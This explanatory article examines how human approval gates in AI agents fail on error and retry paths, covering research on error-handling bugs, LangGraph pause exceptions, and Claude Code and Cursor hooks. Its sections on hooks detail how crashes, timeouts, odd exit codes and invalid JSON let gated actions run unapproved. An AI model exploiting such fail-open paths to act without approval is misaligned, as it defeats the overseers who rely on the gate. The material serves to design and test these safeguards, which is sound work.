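# Why human approval gates in AI agents fail on exception and retry paths, and how to test them

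## How an approval gate works and what it must guarantee

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some of those actions, such as making a payment, deleting a database or emailing a thousand customers, are hard to undo. Many agents therefore contain an approval gate, which holds an action until a decision on it arrives, usually from a person. If a server crashes, a message goes missing or the person who has to decide is asleep, a gate that normally works well can release an action without approval, run it twice or lose it, even when nobody has tried to bypass the gate.

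### The scaffold and the tool call

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. Surrounding software gives the model the current state of the task, searches the model's output for tool calls, runs them and returns the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, command or web service with particular arguments.

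The software around the model is called the agent scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term broadly, as additional software that helps AI models perform certain tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), based on the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, defines scaffolding as the control loop, the tool definitions, the management of stored state, and the strategy for choosing what the model sees. Many engineers call it a "harness", and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms.

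This division of labour makes a gate possible. The model only produces text that names a payment tool, and the scaffold can check that text before it runs anything. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval among the controls that fit at this point. Developers can build the pause for approval with, for example, an interrupt, which suspends the run from inside its own code, or a hook, a function that the scaffold calls just before each tool call.

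Agents vary widely in how much they gate. Among the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared, Google's Gemini CLI prompts the user about each tool call by default but has a mode that approves everything, while the open-source agent Pi runs its built-in tools without prompting. Amazon's cloud guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewers who see every action end up approving actions without scrutiny. It recommends letting read-only operations run without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

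### One refund in eight steps

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a $4,000 espresso machine arrived broken. The shop's support agent looks up the order and the returns policy, and the model produces a tool call to refund $4,000. The shop lets small refunds run without review, but large ones are gated actions, meaning they may run only after approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight. When nothing fails, the refund passes through eight steps.

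1. Create the request. The scaffold recognises a gated action and builds an approval request instead of running the tool. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the request holds the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, and it carries a unique identifier.

2. Store it. The scaffold saves the request together with the state of the run, so that both outlast the process that created them. AWS advises storing the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, before anyone hears of the request.

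3. Notify the reviewer, the person who approves or refuses. The message may travel by email, through a queue to an approval application or, as in *SemaClaw*, as a chat message with two buttons. The shop's finance manager sees the amount, the order and the complaint.

4. Wait. LangGraph, an agent library from LangChain, waits indefinitely unless the developer arranges otherwise. An expense-approval example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives up after seven days, and the shop uses the same limit. The agent need not stay running meanwhile, since the saved state is enough to continue from.

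5. Receive the decision. The manager approves after two hours. Other requests may be open at the same moment, so the gate uses the identifier to match the answer to the $4,000 refund.

6. Resume the run, that is, continue it from its saved state. Here designs diverge. LangGraph restarts the interrupted unit of code from its first line and hands it the decision when it reaches the pause again. One of Cloudflare's tools reruns the agent's code as well, but takes the results of calls that had already finished from a log. After a refusal, the model would instead receive a denial message and could tell the customer.

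7. Execute the action. The scaffold sends the approved refund to the payment service. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policy first if the pause was long, because the world may have changed since the request.

8. Record the result. The payment service returns a confirmation number. The scaffold stores it, closes the request and passes the result to the model, which writes to the customer.

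Each of these steps can go wrong. The table gives one example for each, next to what the shop's database shows when the step goes well.

| Step | Stored status if all goes well | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the request | nothing yet | The list of gated actions fails to load |
| 2. Store it | pending | The database rejects the write |
| 3. Notify the reviewer | pending | The message never arrives |
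| 4. Wait | pending | The server restarts |
| 5. Receive the decision | approved | The answer comes after the seven days |
| 6. Resume the run | approved | Two servers resume the same run |
| 7. Execute the action | approved, although the money has left | The payment goes through but the reply gets lost |
| 8. Record the result | executed, with confirmation number | The scaffold crashes before it writes the result |

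None of the eight steps requires a human to make the decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows "a person or policy" to approve or reject, and the decision returns by the same route either way. Researchers in AI control study how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if those systems work against their operators. The automated oversight checkpoints they use rely on the same mechanism of storing a request, waiting and returning a decision.

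### Faults, errors and failures

In dependable computing, "failure," "error" and "fault" have distinct meanings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it stays dormant until it produces one.

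In the shop, the fault might be a bug in the code that matches answers to requests. While only one request is open, the bug has no effect. Then a second request arrives, for a $5,000 refund to another customer, and the manager approves that one, but the buggy code marks the $4,000 refund as approved. The database now contains an error. If a later check compares the manager's answer with the request and stops the payment, the error never becomes a failure. If the money leaves, it has become one. (Programmers also use "error" for a problem that running code reports, and an error handler is the code that runs in response to such a report.)

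Faults can also come from outside the system, such as a lost message or a payment provider outage. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if an internal fault already leaves the system open to it. So although the shop cannot prevent its provider's outages, it can fix the weakness in its own code that would let an outage lead to an unapproved payment.

The happy path is the sequence of steps in which every component answers correctly and on time. It includes timely refusals as well as timely approvals. An exception path is any sequence that runs because a component failed, was late or restarted. On such a path the system may be in a degraded mode, with a component missing or replaced by a weaker substitute. A gate that cannot give a decision may fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which holds or refuses it.

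Exception paths far outnumber the happy path. If each of the eight steps can fail, run late or restart, there are 24 exception paths with a single fault and another 252 with faults at two different steps. Many of these will be harmless, but a developer who has only watched the refund succeed has not seen any of them.

### Four guarantees

We need the same standard for every path to judge whether a gate worked correctly. Here, a request means a stored record with its own identifier and one proposed action, which consists of a tool and all its arguments. An execution means one occurrence of the action's effect in the world, which in this example is one transfer of $4,000 to the customer. A sound gate provides four guarantees.

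1. No gated action runs without an earlier approval of that same action.
2. One approval permits at most one execution.
3. A refusal or an expiry is final for that request: no execution ever follows from it.
4. Every request reaches a recorded end.

In the first guarantee, "same" means the same tool with the same arguments. An approval of $4,000 to this customer does not cover $4,400, or $4,000 to another account. For workflows in which a separate system handles approval, LangChain likewise says that a changed request needs a new job and may not rewrite the old one. Some gates let the reviewer edit the request before answering, in which case the approval applies to the edited version.

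The second guarantee sets only an upper limit, so it does not ensure that an approved refund gets paid. It also rules out the standing permissions that some toolkits offer. In the optional trust mode of Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, one answer can cover every later call to the same tool for the rest of the session. Such a permission is better understood as exempting those later calls from the gate. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable, but for high-risk operations it would either prohibit them or require regular reconfirmation. The $4,000 refund needs its own approval.

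If the manager finds the old message on the ninth day and presses "approve", the right action has been approved, so the first guarantee alone would let the payment run. The third guarantee is needed to prevent that. The agent may ask again, but it has to create a new request, and the manager has to answer that one.

A request's recorded outcome can be execution, refusal, expiry, or abandonment by the shop for a stated reason. A log of decisions alone can't capture all of these. The audit table in Cloudflare's example accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so it can't show that a request expired or whether an approved refund was paid. An application built on that example has to record those outcomes somewhere else.

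### Why holding everything is not enough

The first three guarantees are safety properties, which state that something will not happen. The fourth is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) named both kinds of property in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, and later described safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. "Safety" in this sense does not refer to how much harm an action would cause.

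*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives precise definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

Under this test, the first three guarantees differ from the fourth. A complete log of the shop's gate would show exactly when one of the first three broke: a transfer with no approval before it, a second transfer on one approval, or a transfer after a refusal. Nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The fourth guarantee has the form that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. If the refund has been pending for nine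 days, someone may still close it on the tenth, so no finite log can prove that this guarantee has failed.

A gate that holds every action forever therefore satisfies the first three guarantees and breaks only the fourth. It never pays anyone, so it never pays without approval, twice or after a refusal. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) shows the same contrast with a traffic light. Green lights on two crossing roads at once would violate safety, while a light stuck on red violates liveness. A driver waiting at the red light cannot tell whether it is broken or slow.

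A deadline solves the driver's problem. If the shop requires every request to reach a recorded end within eight days, seven for the answer and one for the rest, then a log on the ninth day can show a violation. The requirement is now a safety property that a test can check. But a gate that instantly refuses every request and records each refusal meets all four guarantees without paying any refunds, so the shop also has to check that requests reach the manager and that approved refunds get paid.

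## What production failures show about error-handling code

Whether an approval gate's guarantees hold on an exception path depends largely on its error handlers. The large studies of bugs in agent software do not count approval-gate failures separately, so the most detailed evidence on how error handlers go wrong comes from older systems that store and process data. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) traced 198 failures in such systems from the original fault to the damage users saw.

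### The 198 failures

The failures came from five widely used programs, each designed to run on many machines at once and keep working when a component breaks. Cassandra and HBase are databases. The Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) spreads files over a cluster of machines, Hadoop MapReduce runs large computations on a cluster, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access.

Yuan and colleagues drew the failures from the projects' bug trackers, keeping tickets from 2010 or later with a priority of "major" or higher. They dropped tickets where the reporter was also assigned the fix, to filter out failures in test systems. They then picked about 40 of the remaining tickets per system at random. Two researchers separately reviewed each failure's report, developer discussion, logs, source code and repair, then agreed on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures by hand.

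Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, which here means all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. HBase accounted for 21 of these and Cassandra for two.

### How survivable errors became outages

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software explicitly reported a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. In Java, the language of four of the five systems, code that hits a problem "throws" an exception, and a "catch" block handles it. A hardware defect, a bug or a wrong setting first caused an exception, which the handler then turned into an outage. The table shows what was wrong with the handlers, with failure counts calculated from the published percentages.

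| What went wrong | Share of the 48 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| The handler caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% | 4 |
| The handler was unfinished, with a "TODO" comment in it | 2% | 1 |
| The handler had a mistake specific to the system, which any test that ran it would have exposed | 23% | 11 |
| The handler had a complex mistake | 34% | 16 |
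| Error handling was not the cause | 8% | 4 |

The mistakes in the top three rows add up to 35%. Yuan and colleagues call them trivial because a reviewer could spot them without knowing how the system works.

An HBase failure shows what can happen when a handler only writes to the log. HBase stores a table in pieces called regions and splits a region once it grows past a certain size. During a split, it removes the old region's entry from its catalogue and creates new regions to replace it. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

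```
try {
    split(region);
} catch (Exception e) {
    log("split failed");
}
```

In this case an unreliable file system caused an exception after HBase had removed the old entry but before it had created the new regions. The handler wrote its message and the program carried on. The catalogue now listed neither the old region nor any new ones, so the data was lost. The developers' repair was to retry the split inside the handler. (Retrying has hazards of its own, and other researchers have since analysed 70 bugs in retry code.)

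The HDFS example went wrong in the opposite direction. In HDFS, machines called datanodes hold the files, and a namenode keeps track of which datanode holds what. Each datanode has to register with the namenode:

```
try {
    registerWithNamenode();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    exit();
}
```

The developers wanted a datanode to shut down if its software version did not match. But their handler caught "Throwable", the Java category that covers every kind of exception. When a temporary error in the namenode made registration fail, the handler caught that exception too, and every datanode in the cluster shut down. The fix added a separate handler that retries after a temporary error. Yuan and colleagues still considered the result bad practice, because the broad catch remained and might also catch new exceptions thrown by later code.

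In an approval gate, a handler that logs the error and continues could release a refund nobody approved, while one that stops everything would leave refunds unpaid, including those the manager had already approved.

All but one of the handlers that ignored an error still logged it. Operators could read the log afterwards, but logging the error didn't change what the program did next. One unfinished handler also contained a logging statement, next to a "TODO". That handler took down a MapReduce cluster of 4,000 machines, and the user who reported the failure had to log in to each machine to stop leftover processes.

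The mistakes in the 23% row took more knowledge to recognise, but the handlers containing them did the wrong thing every time they ran. In one HBase failure, a server died just after it had opened a region. When HBase gave the region to another server, it tried to record the region as open a second time. That threw a rare exception, and the handler aborted the whole cluster. A test that triggered the exception even once would have exposed the mistake. Simple tests or reviews of the handlers could have caught these mistakes and the trivial ones, which together account for 58% of the catastrophic failures.

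The complex cases were much harder to foresee. In one, a client computer with faulty memory reported to HDFS that almost every block it read was corrupt. The namenode marked the blocks as unrecoverable for everyone without checking the stored copies, which were fine. The same handling makes sense for most reports of corruption.

Wrong error handling played a part in only 25% of the 150 failures that were not catastrophic, or about 38. Including the catastrophic failures, it played a part in roughly 82 of the 198, and more than half of those 82 were catastrophic. Only four of the remaining 116 or so failures were catastrophic.

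Part of this contrast arises because these systems can survive the loss of a component, so a total outage usually requires the recovery code to fail as well. A study of IBM's MVS operating system in the late 1980s, which Yuan and colleagues cite, found a similar but weaker pattern, with incorrect error recovery causing 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures.

Yuan and colleagues report that many of the mistakes are visible in the catch blocks alone. This is their answer to the objection that almost any bug could count as an error-handling bug, since most of a program's code can run because of some error. HDFS had only 2,652 catch blocks, few enough to inspect.

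### Hard to foresee but easy to reproduce

These failures reached production even though all five projects tested their software thoroughly. One reason is that 77% of the 198 failures needed more than one input event, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a machine. In 88% of those, the events had to happen in a particular order. Each event was ordinary, and testers had tried most of them individually many times.

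Once someone knows the right sequence, though, most of the failures are easy to bring about:

- 90% need no more than three input events.
- 74% are deterministic, meaning that the right sequence always produces the failure.
- 98% need at most three machines, and 84% need at most two.
- 77% can be reproduced by a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program.

Testers can often manage even the failures that depend on timing. Of the 51 failures that were not deterministic, 27 only required an input event to arrive before or after some internal step, which a tester can partly control. One HBase failure lost newly written data when a server that had dropped off the network reconnected during recovery. A unit test for it starts three processes in place of three servers, triggers the events in the order that causes the failure, and counts the surviving writes.

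In 84% of the failures, the logs recorded every event needed to trigger the problem, although a failure typically also produced hundreds of other log messages.

### A checker for the trivial mistakes

Yuan and colleagues turned the three trivial mistakes into rules for Aspirator, a program that examines compiled Java code without running it. Aspirator flags a handler if it is empty or only logs, if its source code contains "TODO" or "FIXME", or if it catches a broad class of exceptions and then shuts the program down. An empty handler can be harmless when the next lines check whether the operation worked, so Aspirator skips the cases like this that it can recognise. If developers had used Aspirator and fixed what it found, they would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems.

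The researchers then ran Aspirator on current versions of nine systems, most of which already used other automatic checkers. It analysed 36,745 handlers and found 121 bugs. It also found 379 bad practices, whose consequences the researchers could not determine, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 findings to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 and rejected 17.

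The developers' comments suggest why such handlers exist. One wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Another marked an empty HBase handler "Will never happen", although the exception could occur if a number grew too large. In a handler in the cloud software CloudStack, a developer asked why the exception could occur and told the reader to ask God. Time pressure is another reason. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers they had written only to make the program compile.

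### Errors that travel through many functions

In the HBase and HDFS examples, the mistake was in a single handler. Often, however, a function cannot handle an error and passes it to its caller, which may pass it on again. *Error Delayed Is Not Error Handled* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) traced 876 pieces of error-handling code in the Linux kernel and ten applications, and found that 42% of the errors reached more than one function.

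In one Linux example, developers added a check to a function that sends messages to hardware, so that it returned an error when a message was invalid. A driver function that relied on it ignored the error. The developers added the check in kernel version 4.0 but did not correct the driver until version 4.16.

The researchers found 153 errors whose handling stayed incomplete across several versions. On average, these errors passed through 16.7 functions and took 44.1 days to repair completely. The study counted only errors that outlasted a version, so these averages apply to bugs that were slow to repair, not to error-handling bugs in general. The team also built EH-Fixer, a tool that uses a language model to repair bugs of this kind, and it fixed 74 of 89 past cases.

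An agent scaffold has similar layers. An error from the payment service may pass through the provider's client library, the refund tool and the code that runs tools before it reaches anything that decides what to do. If one layer discards the error, careful handling in the lower layers achieves little.

Error-handling bugs also remain common enough for new checkers to find them in mature software. In *Cut to the Chase* (2024), Liu, Jia and colleagues ran a tool called EH-Digger on the Linux kernel and 11 applications and found 53 new bugs that developers confirmed.

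OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in web applications, included "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" as a category in the 2025 edition. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in this category. They include detecting an error without acting on it, as in the HBase example, catching a generic exception, as in the HDFS example, and failing open. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* recommends that developers design systems to fail closed instead. The category also covers division by zero and error messages that reveal secrets, so the total number of bugs in it would not show how often error handlers let forbidden actions through.

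### What studies of agent software count

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest count for agents, based on 385 faults sampled from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects written mainly in Python. It assigned 47 of the faults (12%) to a category for failure handling and robustness, which includes suppressed exceptions and recovery mechanisms that do not work. In one, the data platform MindsDB failed to report errors from a delete operation.

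Shah and colleagues also classified the faults by symptom and by cause. Uncaught exceptions were the symptom in 45 cases, and poor error propagation was the cause in 29. These groups overlap, so the two counts can't be added to get a total for error handling. The published counts total 352 for symptoms and 361 for causes, both less than the full sample, so any percentages are approximate.

In the older data systems, Yuan and colleagues found only one case in which developers had not checked for an error at all. They attribute this partly to the Java compiler, which rejects programs that leave certain exceptions unhandled. Python has no such rule, and two thirds of the exception-handling faults sampled by Shah and colleagues surfaced as uncaught exceptions. Agent scaffolds may therefore suffer more from missing handlers, and less from badly written ones, than the data systems did.

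Other studies don't count error-handling bugs separately. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs from five agent frameworks, including LangChain and LangGraph. The most common programming fault, with 51 bugs, was "missing case handling", which covers both unhandled edge cases and features that nobody had built yet. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,268 bugs into eleven types, none of them for error handling. Most of its material came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, where people tend to ask about problems they meet while building an agent.

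*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering approval gates. It identifies 783 workflow bugs in reports from 13 frameworks and derives six bug categories from a smaller set of 31 reports. One category includes pauses for human confirmation that happen in the wrong order or before there is anything to confirm. The paper counts only bugs visible in a workflow's written structure, so it would miss a server crash between the manager's approval and the payment.

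The studies also differ on what bugs in agent frameworks usually look like. Zhang and colleagues found that crashes and error messages were the main symptom in 54% of the bugs they examined. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, examined 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks, including four that Zhang and colleagues also covered, and classified 76% as incorrect functionality. Zhang and colleagues included only bugs with confirmed fixes and used different categories, which may explain much of the gap. The difference matters for an approval gate because developers are more likely to notice a crash than a refund that goes out without approval while everything seems to work.

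There is some evidence that developers test the relevant code lightly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 44% of the fixes came with a test, or about half excluding documentation fixes. The figure was 31% for the layer that runs the agent's main loop and manages its life cycle.

### How far the results apply to approval gates

The 92% figure from Yuan and colleagues can't be assumed to hold for serious gate failures caused by bad error handlers. They warn that their results may not apply to systems earlier in their development, and most agent scaffolds are young. Young software tends to have many ordinary bugs, so error handling could account for a smaller share of failures even if the handlers themselves were worse. The 12% that Shah and colleagues found therefore does not mean that agents handle errors well. Their sample also included 72 faults in software dependencies and installation,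 which would rarely cause a failure in a mature database.

The definition of "catastrophic" is another obstacle to applying the 92% figure to approval gates. If the shop's gate lets a $4,000 payout through without approval, the shop keeps running and its other customers notice nothing. Yuan and colleagues would probably have classed this as an incorrect result. Of the 44 failures they put in that class, only one was catastrophic. By that standard, the 25% share for ordinary failures is a better guide than the 92%. But a gate, like the recovery code in those databases, may be the last thing that keeps a small fault from causing serious harm.

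The sample also leaves out every error that a handler dealt with correctly. Suppose the shop's payment provider times out 1,000 times a year and the scaffold handles 999 of those timeouts correctly. The bug tracker will contain one failure, so faulty error handling will account for 100% of the failures after a timeout, even though the handler worked 99.9% of the time.

For the same reason, the percentages do not show what fraction of handlers are faulty. The Aspirator results come closer, with 121 bugs in 36,745 handlers, or about one in 300. The true rate is probably higher, because Aspirator looks for only three patterns and the researchers counted a bug only when they were sure it could lead to a failure. If all 379 bad practices were bugs too, the rate would be about one in 73.

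The sample is also small, with only 48 catastrophic failures. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 97% for the share due to wrong error handling, and from about 23% to 50% for the share due to trivial mistakes. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48, so the habits of one group of developers strongly influence the result.

In these failures, a survivable fault produces an error, and a handler that has rarely or never run makes things worse. Whatever the exact percentages, this can happen in any program that reports errors and handles them in separate code, including the shop's gate when its database rejects a write or its payment provider stops responding. A gate should have far fewer handlers than HDFS, so its developers can realistically review each one, work out an event that would trigger it, and write a test that causes that event.

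## When the gate's own code raises an error

An approval gate is software, so it can crash, hang or return nonsense while checking whether the $4,000 refund may run. The code after the check usually has only two branches, one that runs the action and one that holds it. A developer has to choose which branch to take when the gate gives no valid answer, and can easily make that choice without noticing.

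Suppose one developer at the shop writes the branches like this:

```
if decision == "refuse":
    hold_refund()
else:
    pay_refund()
```

Another writes them like this:

```
if decision == "approve":
    pay_refund()
else:
    hold_refund()
```

The two programs do the same thing when every decision is either "approve" or "refuse", so tests that use only those answers won't reveal the difference. If a database error leaves the decision empty, the program that holds the refund only on "refuse" pays it, while the program that pays only on "approve" holds it.

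Agent toolkits often settle this question before the shop's developers address it. The answer depends on whether the gate pauses by raising an exception, calls a separate program, or passes the application an approval request as ordinary data.

### A pause built as an exception

When a function raises an exception, it stops, and so does each function that called it, until one of them catches the exception. LangChain's LangGraph uses this mechanism for approvals. A call to `interrupt()` raises a special exception that travels up through the developer's functions to the runtime, the part of LangGraph that runs them. The runtime catches it, saves the state and waits. After the manager answers, the step reruns, and `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of raising the exception. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* describes a similar design in the Locus framework, where developers define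 the pause exception themselves.

The pause works only if nothing catches the exception on its way to the runtime. LangChain therefore tells developers not to wrap `interrupt()` in a try/except block, Python's version of Java's "try" and "catch". But a developer who worries about an unreliable order database might put the whole refund step in one such block:

```
1   def refund_step(order_id):
2       try:
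3           order = load_order(order_id)
4           decision = interrupt("Refund $4,000?")
5           if decision == "approve":
6               pay(order, 4000)
7               return "Refund paid"
8           return "Refund refused"
9       except Exception:
10          log("refund step failed")
11          return "Sorry, please try again later"
```

Line 3 loads the order. Line 4 raises the pause exception, so lines 5 to 8 do not run. Line 9 catches the exception, line 10 logs it, and line 11 returns an apology. Because the runtime receives an ordinary return value, it does not save the pause or notify anyone. No money moves, so nothing unapproved has happened, but the manager never hears about the refund. A search for overdue requests would not find it either, because the scaffold never stored one.

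A small change to the code makes the result much worse:

```
1   def refund_step(order_id):
2       order = load_order(order_id)
3       try:
4           decision = interrupt("Refund $4,000?")
5           if decision == "refuse":
6               return "Refund refused"
7       except Exception:
8           log("approval step failed")
9       pay(order, 4000)
10      return "Refund paid"
```

Line 4 again raises the exception, which skips lines 5 and 6. Line 7 catches it and line 8 logs it. This handler doesn't return, so the function carries on to line 9 and pays $4,000. The log now contains "approval step failed", followed by a payment that nobody approved.

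These handlers are too broad in the same way as the one that shut down the HDFS datanodes, but the fault is easier to detect in testing. The HDFS handler did damage only after an unusual error, whereas `interrupt()` raises its exception every time a new request reaches it. Both versions of the refund step therefore fail on the first large refund, even if every component is working. A test would miss this if it replaced `interrupt()` with a stand-in that returns "approve", because the stand-in raises no exception. A test with a $20 refund would also miss it if the shop's code skips the pause for small amounts.

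The handlers catch the pause because `except Exception` catches `Exception` and every class derived from it, including the pause exception. According to LangChain's *GraphInterrupt*, the pause exception derives from `GraphBubbleUp`. *LangGraph 中断恢复机制*, a blog post on LangGraph's internals, shows that `GraphBubbleUp` derives from `Exception`.

A few Python exceptions don't inherit from `Exception`, including `CancelledError`, which signals that a running task has been cancelled. A pause exception defined the same way would pass through `except Exception`, although a bare `except:` would still catch it. But handlers that should deal with the exception can miss it too. In *fix(prebuilt): handle asyncio.CancelledError in ToolNode*, GitHub user saakshigupta2002 reports such a case in LangGraph's own tool-running code. Its handler missed a cancellation and recorded no result for the tool call,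 which left the chat history invalid and caused later calls to the model to fail.

The repair for the refund step is to keep the pause out of the try block:

```
1   def refund_step(order_id):
2       try:
3           order = load_order(order_id)
4       except ConnectionError:
5           return "Sorry, please try again later"
6       decision = interrupt("Refund $4,000?")
7       if decision == "approve":
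8           pay(order, 4000)
9           return "Refund paid"
10      return "Refund not approved"
```

The handler now covers only one type of error from the order lookup. On the first run, line 6 raises the exception and nothing in the function catches it, so the runtime saves the state and waits. On the rerun, the function loads the order again, which is harmless, and line 6 returns the answer. Line 8 runs only if that answer is exactly "approve". The exception also passes through any function that calls `refund_step`, so those functions must let it through too.

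In the LangChain forum thread *Raising GraphInterrupt Manually*, a user asked about code that caught the pause exception and raised it again. A reply correctly advised against catching the exception, but wrongly said that `interrupt()` does not return the user's answer. The reply's sample code calls `interrupt()`, ignores the result and then runs a database operation. The operation would go ahead even if the reviewer refused it, because any answer resumes the run.

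The answer can also be unusable. Unless the developer specifies a type, LangGraph passes on whatever the approval page sends. If the page sends the text "false" and the code tests `if decision:`, Python treats the text as true because it is not empty, and the refund goes out. From version 1.2.12, developers can declare the answer's expected type. An answer that does not match then raises a validation error, and the application can send a corrected one. Developers can also describe the answer with a JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data, but LangGraph only sends the schema to the approval page as a description of what to ask for and does not check the answer against it.

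Toolkit developers can also make the mistake of handling a pause as an error. *github langchain-ai/langchainjs langchain@1.5.1*, a release note reposted by NewReleases, describes a bug in the JavaScript version of LangChain. When a tool called `interrupt()` directly, LangChain reported the pause as a tool error and the run crashed. The fix keeps the tool call pending until the run resumes.

### A check that runs as a separate program

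Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can check a tool call before it runs by starting a separate script, called a command hook, and passing it the details of the call. When the script ends, it returns an exit code, a number that every program gives the operating system. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure.

Claude Code gives the codes its own meanings, listed in Anthropic's hooks reference. Code 2 blocks the tool call. Code 0 means the script ran properly, and the script can then print a decision in JSON, a text format for structured data. If it prints nothing, the call goes to Claude Code's normal permission rules, which may still block it or require the user's approval. Claude Code normally treats any other code as a "non-blocking error" and sends the call to the same rules.

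Suppose the shop builds its support agent on Claude Code. The permission rules let the refund tool run without a prompt, so that small refunds are quick, and a Python script stops any large refund that has no approval on record:

```
1   call = read_tool_call()
2   limit = read_json("limits.json")["refund"]
3   if call.amount > limit and not approval_on_record(call):
4       exit(2)
5   exit(0)
```

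A colleague renames `limits.json`. When the agent next proposes the $4,000 refund, line 2 raises an exception because the file is missing. The script doesn't catch it, so Python exits with code 1 before running line 4. Claude Code adds a "hook error" notice to the session's transcript, then checks the permission rules, which allow the refund tool. The refund is issued without approval. A programmer at a terminal might spot the notice, but nobody is watching an unattended support agent's transcript.

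Anthropic warns that scripts which enforce a policy should exit with 2, even though 1 is "the conventional Unix failure code." That advice covers deliberate refusals but not crashes. A broken script can block every tool call or none, depending on the error. If the script's path is mistyped, the shell, the program that starts the script, returns a code such as 127 and the tool call continues, as it does after a crash. A syntax error in a Bash script can have the opposite effect, because Bash itself then exits with 2. *Hook Exit Codes*, a guide on a personal project site, warns that this can lock an entire session.

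The same default applies when the script hangs or prints invalid JSON. For most events, Claude Code cancels a hook after 600 seconds unless the user sets another limit. It then discards the hook's output and continues, so a stalled policy script would delay the refund by ten minutes without stopping it.

Hooks can also send the proposed call to a web service over HTTP. The action continues if the connection fails, the reply is plain text, or the status code is outside the 200s. That includes 403 ("Forbidden"), which a web developer might naturally use to refuse a refund. To block the action, the service has to return a success status with the refusal in the body of its reply.

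Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, users can reverse this default by setting `onFailure` to "block" on a command or HTTP hook. Claude Code then blocks the tool call if the hook cannot start, exits with a code other than 0 or 2, times out, gets an HTTP error or returns invalid JSON. This setting would have stopped the refund when the file was renamed. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by asking the agent to run a harmless command while the script is missing, which Claude Code should block.

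The setting helps only when Claude Code can tell that the hook failed, and some failures look like success:

- A refusal can turn into plain text. If a shell startup file prints a greeting before the script prints its JSON, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text. That does not count as a failure, so a script that exits with 0 has in effect raised no objection.
- A later command can replace the exit code. If a shell script runs a policy check that exits with 2 and then uploads some statistics successfully, the script as a whole exits with 0. The script has to stop as soon as the check fails.
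- A script can hide its own error. If its author wraps the policy check in a handler that logs the problem and exits with 0, Claude Code receives a normal reply.

The default can also depend on unrelated software. On Windows, Claude Code runs hooks in Git Bash, a shell that comes with Git for Windows, or in PowerShell if Git Bash is missing. Without Git Bash, some failing hooks block the tool call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. After someone installs Git for Windows, those hooks let the call through when they fail.

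Developers using Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, can instead write the check as a function in their own application. According to Anthropic, if the function raises an exception, the tool call moves on to the normal permission rules and the application receives a warning. If the function exceeds its time limit, Claude Code blocks the call. The same policy function would therefore let the refund continue if the approvals database returned an error, but stop it if the database never replied. Here too, `onFailure` can make exceptions block the call. Catching the exception inside the function and returning an empty object, which means "no opinion", does not count as a failure, so Anthropic tells developers to let errors propagate from a guard.

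Cursor's *Hooks* describes very similar rules for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Exit code 2 blocks the action, while a crash, a timeout or invalid JSON lets it through unless the user sets `failClosed` to true. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported a failure in a hook meant to block `git push`, the command that publishes code changes. The script built its JSON refusal by pasting the blocked command into a text template. This worked for a plain `git push`, but when the command also contained a commit message with quotation marks and line breaks, the pasted text made the JSON invalid, and Cursor ran the command. The user worked around this by building the JSON with a tool that escapes special characters. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

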